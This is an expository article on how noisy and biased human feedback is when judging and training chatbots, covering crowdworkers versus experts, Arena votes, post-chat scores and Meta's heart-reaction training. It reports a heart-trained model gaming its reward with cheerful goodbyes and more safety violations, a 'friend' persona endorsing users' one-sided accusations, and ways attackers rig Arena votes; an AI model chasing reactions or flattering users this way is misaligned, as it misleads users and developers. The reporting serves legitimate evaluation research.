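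The conclusion about twenty models is safer, because models next to each other in the ranking would be about one point apart, and changing the pool of raters typically shifts their scores relative to each other by more than that. But most of the models that swapped places would be nearly equal in quality, and switching to a second group of crowdworkers would cause some of these swaps too.

### Ten translation systems

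Machine translation researchers had already found that changing the raters reordered a longer ranking. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations from 0 to 6. For each of two language pairs, they compared ten sets of translations, some by machines and some by people.

For Chinese to English, eight of the ten translations changed rank when professionals replaced crowdworkers as judges. Professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while crowdworkers ranked them second and seventh and put a machine translation first. For English to German, four of the ten changed rank. One was a human translation written to differ from an earlier one in wording and sentence structure. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, while crowdworkers ranked it fifth, below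 two machine translations.

Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers are biased towards literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. Crowdworkers also saw smaller differences in quality. For English to German, their average scores ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Some of the reordering is probably noise, because only one crowdworker scored each passage, compared with three professionals, and the crowdworkers' averages were so close that small errors could change the order.

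A separate group of professionals marked individual errors in the translations, such as mistranslated phrases or omissions. The ranking based on these errors mostly matched the ranking from the professionals' scores, and it also put the human translations first. This is better evidence than agreement alone, because the second group had to point to the wrong words.

### What a reward model learns from contested labels

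Crowdworkers' and experts' labels can produce the same leaderboard but very different reward models. Suppose crowdworkers prefer one model's legal answers and another model's medical answers, and experts prefer the reverse. Each model wins half its comparisons whichever group judges them, so the leaderboard stays the same. But a reward model learns from the individual comparisons, so in both subjects it would learn opposite preferences depending on which group's labels it was trained on.

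This matters only if the differences between the pools follow some pattern. Random reversals average out in training, as they do on a leaderboard, although the developer then needs more labels. Jha didn't train any reward models and presents the risk to them as a conjecture.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a small Bradley–Terry reward model to the majority labels in MultiPref, pooling crowdworkers and experts, and tested it on new comparisons. The model gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of winning where annotators largely agreed and 80% where they disagreed. Training on every individual label instead lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, so the model became less confident overall but was still about as confident on contested comparisons as on uncontested ones.

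The reward model therefore favors one response even when its annotators are divided, and the developer's choice of annotator pool can determine which one. Zhang and colleagues found that a model that predicts a range of scores for each response was better at telling contested comparisons from agreed ones. This approach only works if the dataset keeps each annotator's label.

### Judging empathy

The two pools are further apart on empathy. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) took 50 conversations from each of four collections. In each conversation, one partner describes a personal problem and the other tries to help. People wrote all the supportive messages, so the results may not apply to chatbot responses. (In one of the collections, the partner with the problem was not a real person.)

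Three experts supplied 3,150 annotations and crowdworkers supplied 2,844, answering 21 questions such as how far the supporter had encouraged their partner to say more. The median kappa across the questions was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the second figure, but its table of results supports 0.33.) The comparison slightly favors the crowdworkers, because Kumar and colleagues measured them against the median of the three experts, which is steadier than one expert's score.

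These experts agreed with each other much more than the three psychiatrists who scored chatbot responses did, probably because many of the questions were about things visible in the text. Kappa between experts was typically about 0.7 for whether the supporter encouraged elaboration or gave unsolicited advice, but only 0.43 for whether the supporter showed understanding by paraphrasing.

Part of the gap between crowdworkers and experts was bias, with crowdworkers giving higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. They also missed remarks that experts considered dismissive. One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts marked as dismissing the partner's feelings. One crowdworker agreed, but three others took the remark as validation, encouragement to say more, or a sign of understanding. In one collection, 48% of the conversations that experts considered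 dismissive had at least one crowdworker who saw validation or understanding in them. No two experts disagreed in this way.

The usual remedies, averaging ratings and training crowdworkers, helped little. The average rating of about three crowdworkers still agreed less with the experts than the experts agreed with each other. In another collection, crowdworkers who had received an hour of training also matched the experts less well than the experts matched each other on some simple questions. But on one such question, whether a response expressed warmth or concern, their kappa with the experts was 0.70, higher than for any pair of experts.

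Whether the experts were right is also debatable. In one collection, the people who received the support also rated it. Crowdworkers' ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did on six questions about how the response made them feel, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the recipients and crowdworkers may both have given high ratings out of politeness. If not, the crowdworkers were better at predicting whether someone would feel understood, and the experts were better at recognising what their field considers good support. A developer of a companion chatbot would have to decide which of these to train for.

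### Writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) studied literary imitation, a task where nobody can look up the answer. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and example texts. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers, recruited through Prolific, then compared the human and AI passages blind, judging which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The writers never judged their own work.

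In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, then repeated the comparison.

| | Writers who chose the AI passage | Kappa among writers | General readers who chose the AI passage | Kappa among general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 29% | 0.58 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Prompted models, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.08 |
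| Fine-tuned models, style | 74% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned models, quality | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |

With plain prompting, writers preferred the human passage on quality almost three-quarters of the time, while general readers preferred the AI passage more often than not. On style, writers again preferred the human passages, but general readers were evenly divided. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages on both quality and style, and general readers did so by a wider margin.

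Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the writers' initial preference for human text as six- to eight-fold, which sounds stronger than the shares in the table because of how they calculate it. Their odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. These odds are inverses, so the result is the square of the ordinary odds. Someone who chooses the human passage 73% of the time prefers it by less than three to one, but squaring those odds gives about seven to one.

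The writers may have agreed partly because they could recognize chatbot text. With plain prompting, they were less likely to choose a passage the more confidently a software detector identified it as AI-written. General readers were much less sensitive to this. The density of clichés, which are a fair reason to mark a passage down, explained about 16% of the link between detector confidence and the writers' choices. If writers also rejected passages just for sounding like a chatbot, their agreement would reflect a shared bias. The detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning had removed most of the signs of AI writing. The writers agreed even more closely about the quality of the fine-tuned passages, although they no longer strongly preferred the human ones, so a shared dislike of AI style does not fully explain their agreement.

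### Were the general readers noisy?

A kappa of 0.08 could come from people clicking almost at random or from careful readers with very different tastes. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected general readers to have diverse tastes, and they describe the result as a distinct pattern of preferences rather than mere noise.

Some of the evidence supports the general readers' judgments. The researchers screened out people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the explanation of their choice. Random clicking would also have split the votes evenly. General readers instead chose the prompted models' passages 57% of the time on quality, too large a majority to be chance over so many judgments, so they shared at least a weak preference.

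*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed written explanations from the same writers and 131 general readers. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. Writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and devices such as imagery. These different criteria help explain why the two groups preferred different texts. But the similar criteria among general readers make differences in taste a less convincing explanation for their disagreement with each other. If most of them wanted a passage that was easy to follow but couldn't agree on which one that was, much of their disagreement looks like noise.

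*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) provides more evidence for taste. It combined five datasets of stories judged by 101 readers and modelled each reader's preferences from 17 measurable features, such as sentence length and how much the emotional tone varied. The clustering didn't use information about who was an expert, but it still separated a group of mainly lay readers, who gave more weight to readability and rich language, from a group of mainly experts, who gave more weight to the development of themes and the rhythm of the prose. Purely random choices wouldn't produce such a pattern. But the clusters may partly reflect differences in the texts each group judged. Some of the critics compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*, while business students compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers.

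Having the general readers judge some of the same pairs twice would have tested the two explanations directly.

For a developer buying labels, the averages may matter more than the cause of the disagreement. Nineteen general readers and three writers judged each prompted pair. If kappa is treated as the reliability of one person's judgment, the standard formula for averages gives a reliability of about 0.62 for 19 general readers on quality and 0.68 for three writers. Three writers cost $22.50 per comparison, and 19 general readers at $15 an hour would cost about $24 if each took five minutes. Either group therefore gives a fairly reproducible average for roughly the same money, but the two averages favour different texts.

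Whether to follow general readers or experts depends on the product. A publisher of popular fiction has good reason to follow general readers, whose preference for easy reading is a legitimate taste. The same preference would do harm if it led people judging legal advice for a tenant to choose a tidy answer that cites an invented statute.

### Which pool LLM judges agree with

Developers often replace both pools with an LLM judge and validate it by checking how often it agrees with people. The result can depend on who those people are. Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons in both orders, and then looked at the comparisons where each model gave the same verdict both times:

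| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three models agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. That gap excludes comparisons where swapping the order of the two responses reversed a model's preference. When Jha includes them, the gap shrinks to between 2 and 4 points. Swapping the order reversed the models' preferences on 24% to 45% of comparisons, a much larger effect than the difference between the crowdworkers and the experts.

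The cause of the lean is unknown. Jha first attributed it to noise in the labels. If that were the cause, more consistent judges should lean further towards the crowdworkers, but they leaned less. Three models are too few to rule the explanation out. Alternatively, the models may have learned crowdworkers' preferences during training, but Jha couldn't test this without knowing what data they were trained on.

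An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found a larger gap in the same direction. GPT-4 chose between pairs of responses to 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. It agreed with lay people 80% of the time, but with dietitians only 64% and with clinical psychologists only 60%. Dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and psychologists 72%. With 25 questions per field, the gap between lay people and experts is only four or five questions. The written explanations are more informative. Experts objected to advice they considered harmful, such as a response that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, and GPT-4 often missed these problems. It also tended to treat more detailed responses as clearer, whereas the psychologists worried that too much detail would overwhelm a client.

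LLM judges don't always agree more with crowdworkers than with experts. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the same 21 questions about empathy as their annotators, and its median kappa was 0.60 with the experts and 0.30 with the crowdworkers. One likely reason is that Gemini received specific questions from published frameworks, along with worked examples, while Jha's judges had to decide which response was better overall. Szymanski and colleagues' main figures also come from that kind of overall question. Telling a judge to act as an expert seems to help less. When Szymanski and colleagues told GPT-4 to judge as a dietitian or a psychologist, its agreement with the real ones rose by four percentage points.

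## Surveys, post-chat ratings and side-by-side votes by users

A developer can ask its users for feedback instead of hiring crowdworkers or experts. It can ask them to rate a conversation after it ends, vote between two responses, or fill out a questionnaire about what a chatbot should be like. But users can decline, and those who answer may not be typical.

### Scores after a conversation

Much of the published evidence on post-chat scores comes from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant. A customer who asked Alexa to chat got one of the competing chatbots at random, without learning which. Customers started over a million such conversations during the competition, according to *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018). At the end of a conversation, Alexa asked the customer how much they would like to talk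 to the chatbot again, on a scale from 1 to 5.

*Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports that fewer than half of the conversations in 2017 received a score, because the other users quit without giving one. Missing scores like these could change the average considerably. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), Liang, Zou and Yu collected scores from 3,608 conversations about films with the chatbot that won in 2018. The average was 3.7, and 44% of these users gave the top score of 5. If as many users again had left without scoring, the true average could be anywhere from 2.4, if all of them would have given a 1, to 4.4, if all would have given a 5. The scores alone can't narrow this range, though users who quit without scoring were probably not the ones who liked the chatbot most.

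The scores that users did give often differed from other people's. An expert looked at 50 conversations that users had scored 5, and gave 27 of them a 4 or lower. Liang and colleagues also had two researchers compare about 400 pairs of conversations and say which would have made them more likely to come back. The researchers agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83), but they contradicted the users' scores on about a third of the pairs:

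| Gap between the two users' scores | Pairs where the researchers preferred the lower-scored conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

A one-point gap therefore predicted the researchers' choice barely better than chance. Level noise explains part of this, since the two conversations in each pair came from different users. The pairs were also hard to judge because all the conversations had the same chatbot, topic and length.

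Not all of the disagreement is evidence of noise in the users' ratings. Users were asked whether they would like to talk to the chatbot again, and they should know that better than a researcher reading the conversation afterwards. The 2017 data provide better evidence of noise, because scores did not correlate with the feedback that users gave in words, and some clearly bad conversations got good scores. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) describes another disparity between users and an expert, on 100 conversations from a later competition, but the expert was one of the paper's authors.

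The rating scale also failed to capture some of users' preferences. Liang and colleagues cite internal Amazon studies in which users who gave several conversations the same score still had a clear order of preference among them. Asking users to choose between two responses would reveal such preferences.

### Votes between anonymous models

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, is a free public website that collects side-by-side votes. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. It then uses the votes to fit a Bradley–Terry score to each model and publishes a ranking.

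*Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024. Google Analytics had counted over a million visitors by that March, so roughly one visitor in ten had voted, although some had come to use a mode without voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues expected voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. The mix of voters also changes. In early 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English, 5% in Chinese and less than 2% in each other language. By mid-2025, Polish and Russian had joined English and Chinese as the most common languages in the roughly 136,000 votes from April to July that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses.

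To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had experts judge a random sample of 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced one of two weaker models. The experts, all graduate students at Berkeley, spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine.

| GPT-4 Turbo against | Users and first expert | Users and second expert | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
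| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues call this agreement high, and attribute most disagreements between users and experts to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But high agreement was easy to reach because GPT-4 Turbo was much better than its opponents. The experts preferred it in 83% to 89% of battles. If those figures leave out ties, someone who always voted for GPT-4 Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with each expert more often than the real users did. In the battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo, this person would also have agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other.

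The votes did rank the models in the right order, which is what a leaderboard needs. Users gave GPT-4 Turbo a win rate of 81% against Llama 2 and 76% against GPT-3.5, while the experts' averages were 88% and 86%. By the formula for random flips, reversing 9% of the experts' labels in the first comparison and 13% in the second would produce the users' figures. But users could also have produced them by overlooking factual errors, if the weaker models made more of them. Neither comparison shows how well users distinguish two almost equally good models.

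Leaderboard scores also compare two versions of the same model only indirectly, since most of the votes behind the scores come from battles with other opponents. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested the odds that Arena's scores imply for such pairs and found them too close to even, by about 9% on a logarithmic scale. If a new version wins 60% of direct votes against the old one, the scores would imply about 59%. This error is small, but more votes against other opponents don't remove it. About 260 direct votes would measure the win rate to within three points.

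### Careless and hostile votes

Some visitors vote without reading. *RSI Arena* (2026), a similar website that ran for four days at an AI conference and online in October 2026, included battles where one answer was deliberately off-topic, and voters chose correctly in 100 of 102. Yet 394 of the 1,685 ordinary votes (23%) failed its checks, which required enough time to read both answers and excluded browsers that mostly failed that test. Voters who don't read both answers can still spot an off-topic one at a glance, but not an invented statute. In a second stage, 9% of votes failed. Conference visitors may be more careful than the general public, so neither percentage carries over to a commercial product.

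In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated how careless votes affect a ranking. They took about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models and assigned random labels to 10% of the votes. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one kept its rank.

If 10% of votes are careless, the effect is about the same as losing a fifth of the votes, and it doesn't favour any model. Half of the random votes would be right by chance, so the flip rate is about 5% if we ignore ties. By the theory of random flips, the votes then keep (1 − 2 × 0.05)², or 81%, of their original information. The ranks moved because many of the 64 models had similar scores and relatively few votes each. Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate the real share of careless voters on Arena.

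Identifying those voters is difficult. Chiang and colleagues compare each person's votes with everyone else's past votes on the same pairs of models, and flag people whose record is improbable. They tested this method on 25 users who had entered meaningless or repetitive prompts and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the 25 abnormal users and one normal user. The normal users had each cast at least 50 votes, whereas the average person on the site had cast fewer than three.

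Low agreement with others is not a reliable sign of carelessness, so filtering annotators by agreement can remove careful ones. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification, but kappa still ranged from only −0.12 to 0.27 for aspects such as organisation and reasoning.

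Hostile votes do more damage because they all push in one direction. A company that wants its model to rise has to recognise the model's anonymous answers, and Zhao and colleagues' software did so in at least 91% of cases, using the model's own word probabilities. In their simulation, when an attacker supplied 10% of a model's votes, each of the three models rose by at least four places. In October 2024 they also tested the live site with a program that sent 100 prompts and voted automatically, choosing only ties to avoid distorting the ranking. It got past the site's two bot detectors, which shows that automated votes could get in, but the share of such votes on Arena is unknown.

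*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top rankings, and cites other work in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million did so. These are worst cases, in which someone picks the votes that matter most. They show how close the leading models are, but not much about how carefully the average person votes.

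Expert labels appear to produce more stable rankings. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) reports that the ranking from MT-Bench, the set of test questions that Jha also used, was much harder to disturb than rankings from public votes. The paper attributes this to the dataset's small size and expert annotators. But MT-Bench ranks only six models, compared with 64 for Arena, which alone would probably make its ranking more stable.

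### The same models, judged more harshly

A website like Arena can't ask someone to vote on the same two answers again, so the nearest substitute is to follow votes on models that never change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and compared only votes on the same pair of fixed models. On average, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Across 14 pairs with enough votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase for every pair.

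Individual voters changed too. When the same internet address voted on the same pair of models more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.3 points a month. But an address can belong to several people, and the questions differed each time. The trend barely changed when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions. The data didn't include the questions' text, though, so they couldn't rule out subtler changes in what people asked.

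One explanation is that voters came to expect more as better models appeared. First-time voters in 2024 were also harsher than first-time voters in 2023, which fits this explanation, since they could have used better chatbots before visiting Arena. Voters' choices between two answers were steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share didn't change during 2024, although it had fallen by several points in 2023, when there were few votes.

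Because voters' standards rise together, the change acts as a bias rather than as noise. This particularly affects scores and labels such as "acceptable". If a developer combines such labels from 2023 and 2024, some answers will count as bad only because people judged them later. Chen and colleagues suggest having people keep judging a few unchanged models and using the change in those verdicts to correct the rest. When they tried this, the average monthly rise fell from 1.4 points to 0.2.

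The most active 1% of addresses cast 22% of the votes used for the ranking, but leaving them out made almost no difference to the trend.

### Questionnaires about what people want

Post-chat ratings and side-by-side votes come from self-selected users, whereas survey researchers choose whom to ask. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, at £9 an hour. This is the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found people contradicting their own scores. The UK and US samples roughly matched the census, and 33 smaller national studies covered other countries. Everyone had to speak English, and the participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

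The participants first filled in a questionnaire about themselves and what matters in a chatbot. Then they had conversations on subjects they chose. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants scored every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". They were an unusual mixture of crowdworker and user, since they were paid but judged answers to their own questions.

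In the questionnaire, participants rated how important qualities such as factual accuracy were to them. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of the best answer. The two sets of ratings were only weakly related. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the subject of the conversation, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the link. For example, someone may value accuracy above everything else but see four accurate answers and choose the friendliest.

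PRISM can't show how noisy the scores are, because each text has only one rater. Suppose one participant gives an answer about abortion an 80, and another gives a different answer to a different question a 40. The first answer may be better, the first participant may be more generous, or the second may have been tired. The variation in scores combines all of these:

variance of scores = differences between answers + differences between people + occasion noise

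If the total variance is 600, differences between answers could account for 500 of it, giving an intraclass correlation of 0.83, or just as easily for 100, giving 0.17. Distinguishing the two cases requires a second score for the same answer. Comparing answers within one conversation removes the effect of the participant's general strictness, but not of their tastes or lapses. Several participants asked nearly the same thing, such as whether God exists, but they usually saw different answers. The 44 contradictions that Ghafouri and colleagues found come from rare accidental repeats, so they can't be used to estimate an overall rate of contradiction.

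Community Alignment, a later dataset from Meta, fills part of this gap. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had annotators choose among four responses to each prompt. Some prompts were given to many annotators, and others were the annotators' own.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they come from | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
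| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Conversations per person (median) | 6 | 26 |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28–90 |

Because ten people judged the same responses, researchers can calculate how much they agree, but separating taste from carelessness would take repeat judgments. The annotators explained their choice for 44% of comparisons. These explanations help because a specific comment, such as praise for measured advice, shows that the annotator read the response.

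For the same project, the polling company YouGov surveyed nationally representative samples in the five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses. Three expressed different values, such as a religious, a secular and a balanced response to a grieving person. The researchers placed people's choices and the usual answers of 21 models on the same two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. In English, nearly all the models' answers were on the secular and self-expressive side, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

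Users' votes can look noisy because none of the responses offered is the one they wanted. When a model wrote four responses to the same prompt in the ordinary way, the set included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. Asking the model for responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. A religious user choosing among four secular answers may decide by length or tone, or pick one at random, and voting more carefully wouldn't help.

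Paying and selecting participants reduces non-response but doesn't eliminate it. PRISM's participants agreed to six conversations each, or 9,000 in total, and completed 8,011. That 11% shortfall is far smaller than the share of Alexa users who left without giving a score, but it excludes people who saw the study advertised and never joined. People who dislike chatbots may have had little interest in joining.

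PRISM's organisers discouraged participants from using language models to answer. In the most relevant measurement, Sehgal and colleagues found that chatbots had contributed to 1.0% of submissions on Prolific, which suggests that automated answers are a small problem there. The problem could be much worse in an open online questionnaire that offers a prize for taking part.

### Whether users can judge what matters

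How well users judge a response depends partly on whether they can know its faults when they rate it. The tenant whose chatbot invented a statute would probably have given it a 5 at the end of the conversation, because it answered her question clearly and she had no reason to doubt the law. If the developer had asked her again after she saw a lawyer, she might have given it a 1.

Emotional support is a harder case, since part of the purpose is to make the user feel better. Suppose a woman writes that her sister cancelled dinner because the sister doesn't care about her. A response can comfort her, suggest other reasons for cancelling, or agree that the sister doesn't care. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured these three behaviours in GPT-5.6's responses to about 3,000 Reddit posts. When told to act as a close friend, the model agreed with the writer's version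 of events more often than it did by default and offered fewer other interpretations. When told to act as a therapist, it agreed less often than by default and offered more interpretations. Both roles made it more comforting.

The researchers then showed 90 of the responses to 94 American adults from Prolific, with about three people rating each. These raters found the friend and therapist roles about equally helpful, scoring them 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. They often missed agreement with the writer's version of events. Two clinically trained annotators both identified a form of it in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters noticed it in 18 of them, or 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

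The title overstates what the study tested, because the raters were judging replies to strangers and were not users themselves. The woman with the sister might notice more readily that a reply agrees with her, because it concerns her own family, or she might welcome the agreement and rate the reply higher. The clinical annotators were not a firm standard either. Their kappa with each other when rating agreement with the writer was only 0.40, and the lay raters' average score matched the annotators' average about as well (0.41), although averaging reduces the noise in both sets of scores. Agreeing with the writer isn't always a fault, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge, because the writer is sometimes right.

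Training on these raters' scores would have little effect either way on the friend's habit of agreeing, and collecting more helpfulness scores wouldn't change this. The developer would have to ask directly whether the model had endorsed a false accusation, and preferably ask someone trained to recognise it.

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on what patients say they want. The researchers surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental disorder in the past two years. Of these, 63% put empathy first among five qualities of good therapy, though the average importance ratings for all five were close, from 4.16 to 4.35 out of 5. Safety was not among the five, so the survey didn't measure how much patients valued it.

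The training labels came from GPT-5, not the patients. Beikzadeh and colleagues turned 150 of the questionnaires into character descriptions, and GPT-5 played 100 of these characters while ranking responses to 2,379 questions from Reddit. It played the other 50 to judge the trained models. A small model trained only on the empathy rankings won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but 47.8% on safety. Training for both qualities lowered the empathy figure to 77.6% and raised the safety figure to 62.6%. Even the empathy-only model ranked above the untrained one on safety. Following the stated preference therefore didn't make the model less safe, but it missed most of the available safety improvement.

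Six licensed clinicians, paid $300 an hour, then compared the untrained model with one trained on all five qualities and safety. They preferred the trained model on every quality, but less decisively than the simulated patients, who preferred it overall on nearly all of the 100 questions. A majority of the clinicians chose it overall on about 70% of the questions where they didn't tie. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves, with a kappa of 0.18 on safety and 0.05 on overall preference. Kappa is low partly because they so often favoured the same model. On safety, leaving out ties, a clinician's choice matched that of the majority of the others 80% of the time.

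The clinicians never saw the model trained only on empathy, so the evidence that patients' stated preferences compete with their safety comes entirely from GPT-5 playing patients. Having clinicians compare the empathy-only model with the balanced one would test this properly, and with 100 questions it would take no more work than the comparison they made.

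## Reactions and replies in deployed chatbots

People also judge chatbots without being asked, by putting a heart on a message, clicking a thumbs-down, or typing a correction such as "no, I said Tuesday". Unlike survey answers and votes between models, this feedback comes from people using the product for their own purposes, and a large company can collect millions of examples for almost nothing. Several companies have trained models on this feedback and tested them on live users, so their results show how it changes a product as well as how noisy it is.

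### Heart reactions on Meta AI

The most detailed account is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used the heart that people can add to a message from the assistant Meta AI by holding a finger on it. Hearts appear on only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers preferred them to thumbs partly because they were more closely linked to people returning. People whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up. This link may not be causal, since people who enjoy the product may both give more hearts and return more often.

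The work had four steps:

1. The researchers collected a million responses from real conversations and labelled each one 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 otherwise. They included extra hearted responses, so that these made up 10% of the data.
2. They trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart from the response and up to ten earlier turns. Given one hearted and one unhearted response at random, it scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time.
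3. They tested whether it could predict reactions to a whole new model. Ten versions of the assistant answered the same 10,000 prompts, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rates that Meta had seen in live tests.
4. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both based on annotators' comparisons. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

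| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and from 19% to 37% for the larger one. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many, so the smaller gain could be due to chance, though the larger one is hard to explain by chance.

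Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the version without the heart reward in about 56% of comparisons, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. Some of this loss may not be specific to hearts, since any third goal competes with the other two. In their results, heart scores generally rose with helpfulness scores but moved in the opposite direction from safety scores, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one.

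Training on heart reactions mainly changed the model's tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. One answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn to a user typing gibberish.

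The goodbyes come from the training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart, because people often react to the last message of a pleasant conversation. The pleasant conversation leads to both the goodbye and the heart, but a reward model trained only on which messages have hearts will learn to give some reward for the goodbye itself.

The correlation of 0.95 doesn't rule out this kind of error. None of the ten models behind it had been trained to earn hearts, so it measures how well the reward model predicts reactions to ordinary assistants. Training a model to score highly is a harder test. When this was done, the reward model's average scores rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The reward model still predicted hearts fairly accurately, so the main question is what a heart indicates about a response.

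### What a missing heart means

The reward model learned from 900,000 responses without a heart, all labelled 0. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a reaction as the joint result of liking a response and choosing to react. If nobody gives a heart to a response they dislike, this means that

P(heart) = P(user likes the response) × P(user reacts, given that they like it)

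Suppose users like half of all messages and give a heart to 0.1%. Then only one liked message in 500 has a heart, and users also liked almost exactly half of the messages without one. If users decided at random whether to react, the missing hearts would only add noise.

People react more readily in some situations than in others. Suppose users like 60% of answers to factual questions and 50% of messages from an AI companion, and give a heart to 0.05% of the answers they like and 0.4% of the companion messages they like. The factual answers then get hearts 0.03% of the time and the companion messages 0.2%, nearly seven times as often, although users like the companion messages less. A reward model trained on these hearts would favour the companion's tone.

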